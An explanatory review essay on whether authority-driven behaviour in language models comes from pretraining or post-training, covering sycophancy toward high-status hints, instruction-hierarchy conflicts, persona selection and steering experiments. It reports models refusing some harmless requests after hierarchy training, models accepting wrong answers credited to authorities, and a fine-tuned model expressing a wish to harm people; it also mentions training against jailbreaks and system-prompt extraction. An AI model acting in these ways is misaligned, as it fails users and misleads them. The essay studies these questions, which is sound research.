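# Does role-based behaviour in language models come from a learned representation of authority or from how the models were trained?

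## What is meant by a persona, authority and a training artefact

Role-based behaviour in a language model is a difference in what the model writes depending on the rank of the character it plays or of the person whose opinion it reads. For example, a model playing a chief physician may overrule a colleague, but defer to that colleague when playing a trainee. It may also agree with a wrong answer more often when the answer is attributed to a physician than to a student. Researchers have reported such differences in models from several makers, in settings ranging from medical exam questions to a simulated prison.

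Role-based behaviour in language models has three competing explanations. The model may have learned how authority works from human text. The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may have produced the behaviour. Or the prompts and scoring used to test the model may have produced it, in which case it might not appear in ordinary use.

### How developers make a model

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, divides the development of such a model into stages. In pretraining, developers run a vast collection of text through the network and adjust the numbers to improve its predictions, which produces a base model.

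A base model continues documents, which takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. If a base model is given a transcript of a user talking to a helpful assistant, it will write the assistant's next line, and people used base models as crude assistants this way.

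Post-training makes the habit dependable. Developers usually begin with instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning), training the base model on sample requests paired with good replies. Preference training comes next. In the standard method, described in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), people compare replies and mark the better one, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the language model's numbers to make high-scoring replies more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Many developers add a round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

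The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of one such sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion more with a larger share of mathematics, code and question answering, then training on long documents. The resulting base model was trained further to produce several models, including one that reasons at length before answering and one that answers directly. Because the intermediate versions are public, outsiders can look for a behaviour at each stage.

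### System prompts and personas

A trained assistant receives its input as a list of messages. The list begins with the system prompt, a block of text that the company running the product writes and the user usually never sees. Changing the system prompt doesn't change the network's weights, so the model could already produce any behaviour it shows in a role, given the right text.

A line or two is enough to give a model a role. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) assigns the role of neurosurgeon in a single sentence: "You are a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience at top medical centers." Other prompts in the paper assign the roles of financial adviser, restaurant owner and classical musician.

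*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) notes that "persona" has no precise definition yet and that researchers use it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". A workable definition is the character or role that a prompt gives the model, or the one the model uses when the prompt gives it none. For commercial assistants, the default is a helpful AI, and traces of it can remain when a prompt assigns another role. In an example from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a prompt cast Llama 3.3 70B as a researcher. When asked who it was, the model replied that it was a researcher, but in the same answer it denied having personal experiences and emotions and mentioned its training.

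Now take two invented prompts.

> You are the chief physician on a hospital ward. A colleague wants to send home a patient whose fever came back overnight. Write your reply.

> You are the junior trainee on a hospital ward. A colleague wants to send home a patient whose fever came back overnight. Write your reply.

Suppose an experimenter runs each prompt 100 times and counts the replies that oppose the discharge: 80 from the chief physician and 50 from the trainee. The difference is the authority gap:

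gap = P(oppose | chief physician) − P(oppose | junior trainee) = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30

A gap of 30 points is not necessarily a fault, since a novelist would probably write the two characters differently too. The gap also doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because "junior trainee" implies inexperience as well as low standing, and a model that hedges in that role may be portraying someone who knows less. Comparing a head of department with a staff physician who has practised for as many years would separate rank from experience better.

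### Three things that go by the name of authority

Role authority is rank that belongs to the model's own character, as in the hospital example. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) studies it by giving two conversing models roles of unequal power. It tests whether their pronouns, and the way each matches the other's small grammatical words, follow the patterns linguists find between more and less powerful people.

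Role authority is hard to separate from plain instruction. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), describing the partner's credentials to a model produced an asymmetry of only 6%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.23). The effect was stronger when the prompt called the model the junior trainee and said that the senior partner's judgment should carry significant weight. The paper interprets this to mean that the model treated the credentials as information and the second wording as an order. That seems right, but the larger effect can't be attributed to rank alone because the second wording does contain an order.

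Speaker authority is the rank or expertise of someone whose view the model reads. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave models medical exam questions followed by a hint that a person "thinks the answer is B", where B was wrong. Only the person changed, from a first-year medical student up to a board-certified physician. When the hint came from the physician, accuracy fell to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. It fell less when the person ranked lower. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports the same pattern in other subjects, for both correct and misleading endorsements. The model does not play a character in either study.

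Message priority ranks instructions by where they sit in the input. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' conduct, OpenAI's own system messages outrank those of the developer who builds a product on the model, and the developer's outrank the user's. Text returned by a tool, such as a web page, has no authority by default. Research papers mostly use a shorter ranking, which *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gives as system over user over tool. Model developers deliberately train models to follow such rules, but models could respond to the other two kinds of authority without deliberate training.

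Role authority, speaker authority and message priority can differ within one conversation. Suppose a developer's system prompt gives the model the role of a trainee and tells it never to suggest a dose, and a user who claims to be a professor of medicine asks for one. Role authority is low, speaker authority is high, and the developer's message has priority whatever the user's title.

Whether a single internal representation of rank underlies role-based behaviour is an empirical question, and the behaviour itself gives some reason to doubt it. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models on contradictory formatting instructions and found that placing one in the system prompt did not reliably make models follow it. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during similar conflicts, such as a system prompt asking for at least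 ten sentences and a user asking for fewer than five. The internal signals that predicted which instruction the model would follow pointed in a different direction in system-user conflicts than in conflicts between a chief executive and an intern. This result comes from one small model, so it doesn't rule out a common mechanism, but it is reason enough not to assume one.

### Reading and altering a model's internal state

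Each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers for every token, called its activations. A representation is a pattern in those numbers that carries information and that later computation uses. Researchers test these two properties with different tools.

A probe tests whether a model's activations contain particular information, such as rank. The researcher collects activations from many prompts, labels each prompt as high rank or low rank, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. The simplest classifier computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. It predicts "high rank" when the total is above zero. If it does well on prompts it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information that distinguishes high rank from low rank.

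In the hospital pair, a probe could succeed just by detecting the word "chief". It should at least work on prompts that convey rank in other words, and even then it shows only that the information is present. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care over what one may conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measures the gap between presence and use by breaking activations into many separate features and deleting some of them. Deleting features that mattered both to a truth-and-deception probe and to the model's output flipped the model's answers far more often than deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe.

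Steering tests for use. The common method begins with the average activations under two contrasting sets of prompts. Their difference is a direction,

v = mean(h under high-rank prompts) − mean(h under low-rank prompts),

and the researcher adds a multiple of it while the model is writing: h becomes h + c·v, where c sets the strength. If a prompt that mentions no rank now yields the chief physician's sort of reply, the direction can cause the behaviour. The reverse experiment removes whatever part of h lies along v and checks whether the authority gap closes.

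*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the example of a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. The network's activations carry the state of each square. When experimenters altered the activations to change one piece from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions for the next move also changed. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds a stricter condition from the philosopher Harding, that a genuine representation must also be capable of being wrong, so correcting it should repair a mistake.

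Steering a model strongly enough in any direction will disturb its behaviour. Zeng found that even a random vector of equal magnitude sometimes changed the length of replies. Steering experiments therefore need a random or scrambled vector for comparison.

### When a pattern counts as stable

An authority gap that shows up once, with one prompt, could be almost anything. It deserves the word "stable" if it passes four tests.

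- **It survives rewording.** The gap should remain when the rank is the same and the phrasing, the order or the language differs. This is a real hurdle: *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) recounts earlier work in which models cooperated more in a game described in English than in the same game described in Arabic or Mandarin.
- **It holds across tasks.** A model that defers to rank on medical questions should also do so on, say, a staffing decision. Otherwise the finding is about medical questions.
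- **It appears under different post-training.** The same base model, given different instruction and preference data, should still show it. Comparing finished models from two companies cannot establish this, because both the base model and the post-training differ. Cross-tuning can, by training each of two base models on both of two instruction datasets.
- **It rests on an internal state that changes behaviour when altered.** This is the steering test, with its controls.

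Kumar and Chopra (2026) come close to a worked example in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, where they studied what happens when a note attributes a wrong answer to a "verified source". In three model families, they changed compliance under three different wordings by shifting the internal signal that separates a source's endorsement from a user's. A related direction, derived from trivia questions, also affected answers about everyday physical tasks. Adding it to trivia prompts that named no source made OLMo-3.1 switch from a right answer to the wrong one in 58.8% of cases. Gemma-4 also followed the false notes readily, but no direction they tried controlled it reliably. It may have no such internal state, or it may have one that this method cannot reach. Because they worked with finished models, the post-training test remains open for all of them.

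Stability is also weak evidence of a behaviour's origin. A habit learned thoroughly in preference training could survive rewording, spread across tasks and leave a direction in the model's activations that can be used to steer it. Only the post-training test provides direct evidence of where the habit came from.

### Two meanings of "artefact"

People who call role-based behaviour an artefact may mean one of two things. The first is that post-training produced it. For example, raters preferred deferential replies, so the model learned to give them. Such a pattern is real behaviour that users will meet every day, and it is an artefact only in the sense that different post-training would not have produced it.

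In its other sense, an artefact is a pattern produced by the measurement. The prompt may have hinted at the expected answer, which psychologists call a demand characteristic, or the scoring may have counted a change of tone as a change of decision. Such a pattern could vanish when the experimenter changes the test, even if the model stays the same. Ettinger and colleagues point to similar problems in studies of reinforcement learning. In some, test questions had leaked into the earlier training data, so meaningless rewards seemed to help as much as correct ones. In others, repairing the prompt template did more than the training under study.

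The contrast between "a learned representation" and "how the model was trained" is also unclear, because pretraining is a training procedure and post-training can create representations. Pretraining and post-training are not cleanly separated either. The developers of Olmo 3 deliberately put instruction data into midtraining, so their base model had seen assistant-like text before post-training began. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) goes further and inserts short first-person reflections by an invented, well-behaved persona into the pretraining documents. It is more useful to ask which stage produces the behaviour, and whether the result holds for one prompt, one model, one training recipe or most models that learn from human text.

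The answer determines what needs fixing. If preference data taught a model to defer to rank, its developer can change the data and repeat a stage that takes comparatively little compute. If the measurement is at fault, the experiment needs to change. If pretraining is the source, every assistant built on that base model starts with the tendency, and the developer must either change the pretraining text or suppress the behaviour afterwards in each assistant. Suppression can work while the tendency remains in the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took directions for traits such as malice and flattery from early versions of OLMo-3, and these still steered the finished assistant, although preference training had weakened their effect.

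Developers often train a new model on the replies of an older and stronger one, a method known as distillation. A habit that began in one company's post-training could also be inherited this way by another company's model, even if the two models don't share a base model.

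## The case that models learn authority from human text

People often signal rank when they write, mostly without meaning to. A managing director writes "I need this by Friday", and an employee asks whether Monday would be all right. Novels, court transcripts and hospital dramas are full of people who give orders, ask permission or quote an expert to end an argument. One explanation of role-based behaviour is that a base model learns these patterns because it can't predict such text well without them, and that a role prompt then selects from what the model has learned.

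### Why predicting text involves rank

Training to predict human text would push a model to learn who has authority. Suppose senior people in a collection of office emails phrase 80% of their requests as orders, junior people phrase 20% of theirs that way, and both groups make the same number of requests. A model that ignores rank can do no better than give an order a probability of 0.5. The usual measure of prediction error is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the wording that actually came next, so this model's error is 1 bit per request. A model that works out who is senior has an error of 0.72 bits. Over trillions of tokens, any clue to rank helps reduce the error, whether it is a job title, a form of address or who waits for whom to speak.

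Learning how people in different roles talk is nearly enough for a model to show role-based authority. A model that has learned how chief physicians talk will write like one when a prompt gives it that role. The difference in authority between its responses as a chief physician and as a trainee would then roughly match the difference between chief physicians and trainees in its training text.

Speaker authority is more complicated, because a speaker's rank is also evidence that they are right. A physician's answer to a medical question is more likely to be correct than a student's, and the text that follows is more likely to agree with it. A model that sides with the physician may have learned who tends to be right, who tends to get their way, or both. Exam questions can't separate these explanations because they have correct answers. A dispute over the length of a blog post is a better test,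 since there is no correct answer for a chief executive to know better than an intern.

Some findings fit this explanation. *Belief in Authority* (2026) gave models different role labels and put them in a group discussion. Models in authoritative roles held their positions while those playing the general public gradually gave way, even when the experimenters controlled the content of the conversation. Roles that carried expertise or personal admiration had more influence than roles that carried only formal office, which the paper compares to findings in human social psychology. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) showed models unanimous answers credited to experts, friends or other language models. Experts swayed the models much more than the other two groups did, towards both right and wrong answers, while nine friends had almost the same effect as nine other models.

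Both patterns resemble human behaviour, as we would expect if the models learned them from human text. But the resemblance doesn't show at which stage the models acquired them, because people also write the instruction data and rate the replies.

### The persona selection model

The idea that a language model plays characters is older than the current generation of assistants. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) traces it to the "simulator" account, which the pseudonymous writer janus set out in 2022 and Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed in 2023. On this account, a base model can produce a physician, a Shakespearean villain or a conspiracy theorist, depending on the text so far, but these characters are short-lived and none is the model's real self.

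Marks and colleagues, who credit these forerunners and claim no originality, keep the large cast but give one character a special place. They call it the Assistant, and their persona selection model describes how it comes about:

1. In pretraining, the model learns a probability distribution over personas. This includes rival hypotheses about the Assistant, which might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
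2. Each post-training example counts as evidence. Hypotheses on which the Assistant would give the desired reply gain probability, and the others lose it.
3. The result is still a distribution, so the system prompt and the conversation can narrow it further.
4. What the model writes then depends largely on what the selected character would do.

The second step has the form of Bayes' rule. For an input x and a desired reply y,

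P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) × P(y | x, persona).

Suppose a base model gives equal probability to two versions of the Assistant, one that defers to people with titles and one that judges arguments on their merits. The post-training data contains a dialogue in which a professor makes a doubtful correction and the Assistant accepts it. If the deferential version would accept such a correction 60% of the time and the other 20%, the probability of the deferential version rises from 0.50 to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. A second such dialogue raises it to 0.90.

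In this made-up case, the base model had already learned both characters, and post-training determined which one users would see. So someone can accept the persona selection model and still attribute an authority gap to post-training. The learned-from-text view also claims that the difference between high-rank and low-rank roles already exists in the base model and that post-training mostly leaves it unchanged. The essay is about character in general, so applying it to rank is an inference.

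Marks and colleagues do not claim that their model explains everything an assistant does, or that the Assistant is one consistent character. They accept that post-training can add new skills, such as formatting calls to a software tool.

Much of the evidence for Marks and colleagues' account comes from experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a language model to use archaic names for birds, and it began answering other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, giving the number of US states as 38. In another, training on insecure code led a model to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that the training made a certain sort of character more likely, and the character's other traits came with it. If that is right, training a model on a few examples of deference to professors could make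 it defer to judges and generals as well.

The features that researchers find in a base model's activations mostly carry over to the assistant built from it, which favours the view that post-training reuses what the base model learned. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. However, the new features often concern refusals, questions about the model's emotions and responses to false information. Tests of speaker authority usually give the model a false answer to accept or reject, so a few new features could matter a great deal in those tests. Marks and colleagues also warn that reused features may be easier to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

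If models learn about rank from text, rank might be one of the main ways their personas differ. Beckmann and Butlin summarise a study that looked for the directions along which activations varied most across 275 roles in three models. The strongest direction was nearly the same in all three, with correlations above 0.92, and ran from roles such as teacher and librarian to ghost and demon. The second ran from collectives to individuals in two of the models, and from informal to systematic in the third. Neither direction is rank, so although a model could still represent rank along a weaker one, the study gives no direct support to the view that models learn authority from text.

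### System messages and chief executives

Ordinary writing often mentions chief executives and interns but contains nothing quite like a system message. If models learn authority mainly from text, an instruction attributed to a chief executive should influence them more than one in a system message. *Control Illusion* (AAAI 2026) compares the two.

Geng and colleagues began with 100 everyday writing tasks, such as drafting an email or a story, and added two constraints that no reply could satisfy together. There were six kinds of conflict:

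- English or French
- all capitals or all lowercase
- at least 300 words or fewer than 50
- at least ten sentences or fewer than five
- including two keywords or avoiding them
- using the word "like" at least five times or fewer than twice

Each constraint had priority in turn, which gave 1,200 prompts. A second set of prompts expressed the same conflicts in longer, more natural language. A program could check which constraint a reply satisfied.

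The experimenters put the priority constraint in the system message and the conflicting constraint in the user's message. They used three arrangements: the task only in the user's message, the task in both messages, and an added statement in the system message that the model must always follow the system message's constraint. They tested each arrangement with two prompt lengths, which gave six settings per model.

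| Model | Obeyed a single constraint (short prompts) | Obeyed the system message in a conflict (average) | Range over the six settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 9.6% | 8.7–11.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 10.1% | 6.6–18.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9% | 16.4% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 29.9% | 14.5–47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 40.8% | 26.4–63.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4% | 45.8% | 41.8–54.2% |

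All six models could follow the constraints one at a time, so lack of skill doesn't explain the low figures. Larger models weren't always more obedient; GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini. Few replies mentioned the contradiction, ranging from 0.1% for Qwen to 20.3% for the larger Llama.

The models were also biased towards certain constraints, whichever had priority. All six leaned towards lowercase, more sentences and leaving the keywords out. They differed on length, with Qwen strongly favouring short replies and the smaller Llama long ones. Geng and colleagues suggest that the shared biases may come from pretraining text, which is mostly lowercase, or from a common network design, and that the differences more likely reflect how each company builds and trains its models. Their explanation for the shared biases is plausible for lowercase but less clear for the number of sentences,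 because different companies' raters could all have rewarded fuller answers.

For the social test, the experimenters put both constraints into a single user message and credited them to people or publications of different standing. The pairs were a chief executive and an intern, a paper in the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, and a majority and a minority of people surveyed. They ran this test on three of the six models. The score counts only replies that satisfied exactly one constraint, and gives the share in which the higher-ranked one won:

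share = high-rank wins / (high-rank wins + low-rank wins).

Subtracting it from 100% gives the low-rank share, which is the second number in each cell below.

| Model | System / user | Chief executive / intern | *Nature* / blog | Majority / minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4 / 85.6 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 57.3 / 42.7 | 65.8 / 34.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 / 76.4 | 32.4 / 67.6 | 36.8 / 63.2 | 62.0 / 38.0 |
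| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5 / 52.5 | 70.0 / 30.0 | 73.2 / 26.8 | 77.8 / 22.2 |

In every row, the social framings score higher than the system message. Geng and colleagues conclude that social structures learned in pretraining act as "latent behavioral priors", tendencies that models have without being told to rank one source above another. They also conclude that these priors may outweigh the effects of post-training.

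### How much of this is rank?

The social test differs from the system-user test in both the kind of authority it uses and where it places the constraints. The system-user test puts the constraints in separate messages, with the favoured one first, away from the user's request. The social test puts them side by side in the user's message. Moving the favoured constraint into that message could explain all of Qwen's rise from 14.4% to 54.0%, even if the chief executive's authority had no effect.

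An instruction's position in the input affects whether models follow it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied position separately from message type and label, and scored almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases, while OpenAI's gpt-oss followed the policy in most of the cases where it acted. A low score for the system message may therefore reflect its position and how a particular company trained its model, and doesn't establish that social rank strongly affects which instructions models follow.

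A fairer comparison is with two constraints in one message and no names attached. That result follows from the design of *Control Illusion*, which gave each constraint the high-rank label and the low-rank one, in both orders, so a model that ignored the labels would side with high rank in 50% of the conflicts it resolved.

The three models behave quite differently relative to that baseline. GPT-4o-mini favoured the chief executive by 20 points more than chance, and Qwen by 4. Claude followed the intern in about two conflicts out of three and preferred the blog to *Nature*. The view that models learn authority from text gives no reason to expect Claude's preferences.

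When effects are measured from an even split, the claim that social framing has a stronger influence than the choice of message holds only for GPT-4o-mini. Placing a constraint in the system message moved Qwen 35.6 points from 50%, in the unintended direction, while even the majority framing moved it only 15.8 points. Claude shows the same pattern as Qwen.

Two points favour the view. First, the models' fixed preferences pull the scores towards 50%. If Qwen ignored rank in four of the six kinds of conflict because it always chose the same constraint, an overall score of 54% would mean about 62% in the other two, assuming that it resolved each kind equally often. Second, the framings had the same order of strength in all three models, with the chief executive weakest, the journal slightly stronger and the majority strongest. *Belief in Authority* likewise found that expertise counted for more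 than office. The order could come from shared text, although the wording of the prompts may contribute, since a chief executive "requires" something and a journal article only recommends it. Also, the framing that worked in all three models was the majority, which involves numbers more than rank.

A later rerun with different models does little to strengthen the case. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, used the same social framings to test a method for altering a model's internal state. With short prompts and no alteration, Llama-3.1-8B followed the chief executive's constraint in 42.1% of replies, Qwen2.5-7B in 34.2% and Llama-3.1-70B in 42.5%. They describe these results as a strong tendency to follow the social framing. But the percentages are shares of all replies, including those that satisfied neither constraint, and they mean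 little without the intern's share. A figure of 42% would show a clear preference for rank if the models followed the intern's constraint in 20% of replies, but almost no preference if they followed it in 40%.

*Control Illusion* allows a rough estimate of how often each of two conflicting constraints would be followed if rank had no effect. Llama-3.1-8B obeyed a single constraint 80.3% of the time. If it satisfied one of two conflicting constraints just as often, each would be followed about 40% of the time. The same calculation gives 43% for Qwen and 45% for the larger Llama, and both models followed the chief executive's constraint less often than that. Conflicts may produce more replies that satisfy neither constraint, which would lower these estimates, so the figures don't rule out an effect of rank.

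### Whether it came from pretraining

Even a clear preference for the chief executive wouldn't show where the model learned it. Geng and colleagues reason that post-training introduced the system and user roles, whereas social hierarchy is everywhere in pretraining text. Both are true, but instruction data is also full of social hierarchy, and a model can apply a habit beyond the examples it learned it from. GPT-4o-mini was the model most responsive to rank, and OpenAI's training in message priority could have made it more sensitive to anything that resembles a chain of command.

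However, Zeng found different internal signals in system-user conflicts and social conflicts, which is some evidence against a simple carry-over from one to the other.

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that models generally give way more often when the user claims more expertise. This is much as we would expect if models learned authority from human text, but the paper attributes it to alignment training, so the question remains open. A claim of expertise made Mistral 3.2 and Qwen2.5 more likely to give way in general, whereas in GPT-5.4 it only changed how strongly yielding depended on the model's uncertainty.

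Geng and colleagues did not test a base model, which could have helped show whether the behaviour came from pre-training or post-training. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that did make this comparison. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a user is about to flip a coin to decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, and had the model continue the user's words. In one example, the model assigned a probability of 88% to the outcome that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Its base model typically assigned the two outcomes about equal probability. This difference makes post-training the obvious source of the bias, which one might otherwise have attributed to stories in which things turn out well for the main character.

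### What the view predicts

A theory about characters in text can explain almost anything after the fact. When Marks and colleagues posted their essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that they could have explained the opposite of most of their results equally well. If training on insecure code had left models harmless, they could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. The reply was that the training examples looked malicious, and that the bird-name result would be hard to explain in reverse. The reader largely accepted the point about birds but still wanted surprising predictions made in advance. The view that models learn authority from text can provide some such predictions.

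**Base models should show the authority gap.** Since a base model continues documents, an experimenter could write the same hospital scene twice, changing only the speaker's rank, and compare how likely the model is to continue each with opposition to the discharge. Post-training could widen or narrow the gap without contradicting the view. If an assistant shows a gap and its base model shows none in well-matched scenes, the view is wrong about that behaviour.

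**The gap should persist when the instruction data changes.** In a cross-tuning experiment with two base models and two instruction datasets, assistants built on the same base model should have similar gaps, whichever dataset they were tuned on. The gap may differ between assistants with different base models, even if they share a dataset, provided the base models already treated rank differently before tuning. If the base models learned to treat rank similarly because they trained on similar text, all four assistants should have similar gaps.

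**The gap should extend to unfamiliar ranks.** Suppose a story mentions in passing that a "tosk" stands up when a "velmar" enters and never speaks first. A model that has learned how authority works in general should then give more weight to what the velmar wants, even though it has never seen either title. How the story conveys rank also matters. Joswin and colleagues, whose medical titles had a graded effect, discuss a study in which describing people as beginner, intermediate or advanced changed agreement by no more than 4.4%. They argue that such descriptions convey skill without social standing, though the speakers in that study also vouched for their own expertise. If they are right, the velmar's status should matter more than a statement that velmars are competent. A habit from post-training could also spread to new titles, so the experiment needs to include base models. If invented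 titles have no effect even in base models, models may have learned only what usually follows particular titles, such as "CEO" and "physician". Those associations could still come from human text, but they would not be a general grasp of authority.

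## The case that instruction and preference training produce the pattern

A base model given the prompt "You are the senior expert" might continue with the next line of a play or a job advertisement. An assistant usually treats the same words as a request to act like a senior expert, because its developer trained it to follow instructions. The second explanation of role-based behaviour is that this training produces most of the authority gap. On this view, the model treats ranks in a prompt as instructions about whom to follow, and preference training also makes it more likely to agree with whoever is asking.

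Shared training methods would also explain why models from different companies behave alike. Most developers use instruction tuning followed by preference training, and several now also train models to rank instructions by source. If these methods teach a model to obey and to please, companies that use them will get models that defer in similar ways, even if their base models differed in how they treated rank.

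### Credentials and orders in a film-review task

Emilio Barkett's master's thesis at Columbia University, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, provides the most direct behavioural evidence. Barkett adapted a 1972 experiment in which the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues led airmen of equal rank to believe that their partner's rank differed from their own. The airmen judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white, saw their partner's answer and could change their own. Barkett's version has four steps:

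1. Two instances of a language model separately rate the same film review from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive).
2. A prompt introduces each model to its partner.
3. Each model sees both ratings.
4. Each model gives a final rating, after a reminder that it is legitimate to take a partner's judgement into account.

A model counts as deferring if its final rating moves more than 0.01 towards its partner's first rating. The credentials-only prompts mentioned earlier came from a pilot, where the gap in deference was 6 points. Barkett then rewrote the prompts to call one model the "senior expert and team leader" and the other the "junior trainee", and to state whose judgement took precedence. With two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, the junior then deferred in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%, a gap of 35 points.

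The main experiment had six conditions of about 500 trials each. Some paired two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, and others paired GPT-4.1-nano with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Second model (the first is always GPT-4.1-nano) | Rank of first / second | First model deferred | Second model deferred | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | senior / junior | 24.1% | 59.2% | 35.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | equal | 42.5% | 44.1% | 1.6 |
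| GPT-3.5-turbo | senior / junior | 37.1% | 77.6% | 40.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | equal | 75.7% | 77.9% | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | none given | 75.8% | 75.4% | −0.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | junior / senior | 77.1% | 74.1% | −3.0 |

Barkett concludes that models respond more to procedural instructions, such as whose judgement to favour, than to social signals, such as a PhD, and suggests that preference training causes this difference.

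The results fit this interpretation but don't establish it. The revised prompt introduced job titles, told each model its own place in the hierarchy and said whose judgement counted, and any of these changes could have produced the larger gap. Testing the titles and the statement about precedence separately would show which one mattered. The pilot also doesn't rule out an effect of credentials, since a real difference of 6 points could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

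Barkett also concludes that ability dominates rank when the models differ in ability. GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in 74–78% of trials whatever its rank, and making it the senior partner didn't reverse the hierarchy. But when the two models had equal rank, the stronger one deferred almost as often as the weaker one, which is hard to explain if ability decides who defers. Each model also had little evidence of its partner's ability, because it saw only one number from its partner's work.

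The scoring may explain the high deference rates in mixed pairs. Two copies of one model will often give a review the same rating, which leaves neither able to move towards the other, so the trial counts as one without deference. Different models disagree more often, so they have more chances to defer. If this is right, the experiment shows that GPT-3.5-turbo largely ignored rank and that GPT-4.1-nano deferred less when the prompt called it senior, by 18 points when paired with a copy of itself and by 39 when paired with GPT-3.5-turbo.

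Barkett tested two small OpenAI models on one task with a single exchange. Barkett acknowledges that OpenAI's training may have made them unusually responsive to explicit hierarchy, and that their training text almost certainly included Berger's study. There was no base model for comparison, so the link to post-training is an inference.

### Titles without orders

If rank affects models only when they are instructed to defer to it, a title alone should have little effect. *Belief in Authority*, by Junhyuk Choi and colleagues, comes close to testing this. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 each played both sides of a 12-turn discussion about which of two pieces of writing was better. One agent was always the "General Public", and the other had one of nine authoritative titles, such as judge, mentor or specialist. The experimenters chose this task because it seldom has a correct answer that the agents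 would converge on anyway. They changed only the title in the prompt. The prompt told every agent to think critically for itself and gave no agent's opinion precedence.

In the content-controlled version, the experimenters took conversations between two General Public agents and changed only the second agent's title. On one of the two datasets, the second GPT-4o agent's first verdict matched the first agent's opening verdict in 91.3% of cases when both were labelled General Public, compared with 53.8% when the second was labelled a judge and 73.8% when it was labelled a mentor. A title without any command seems to have made the model less likely to agree with the previous speaker.

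The effect was much weaker in DeepSeek R1. Agreement fell from 93.8% to between 80.0% and 87.5% on the same dataset, and on the other dataset the authoritative titles didn't consistently lower it. Part of GPT-4o's drop may come from ties, because its authoritative agents scored both texts equally in 12–45% of cases in the free discussions, and a tie doesn't match a verdict that favours one text. The General Public agents didn't move towards partners who gave a tie, so a title had influence only when the agent holding it favoured one text.

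A defender of the training view could answer that "You are now a judge" is also an instruction, and that a judge who adopted every previous speaker's opinion would be following it badly. This is plausible, but it makes the view harder to test because every role prompt then counts as an instruction. Behaviour in finished assistants can't settle the question, so defenders of the view need evidence about what training changes.

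### Training models to rank their instructions

Message priority is the only kind of authority that developers openly train. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained it into GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels and credits the earlier paper with the first training-based approach.

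Wallace and colleagues trained a model on two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts and placed the parts in messages of different priority. They trained the model to reply as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had not seen the lower-priority instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't proceed.

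This training made the model 63% better at resisting attempts to extract its system prompt. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused some harmless requests.

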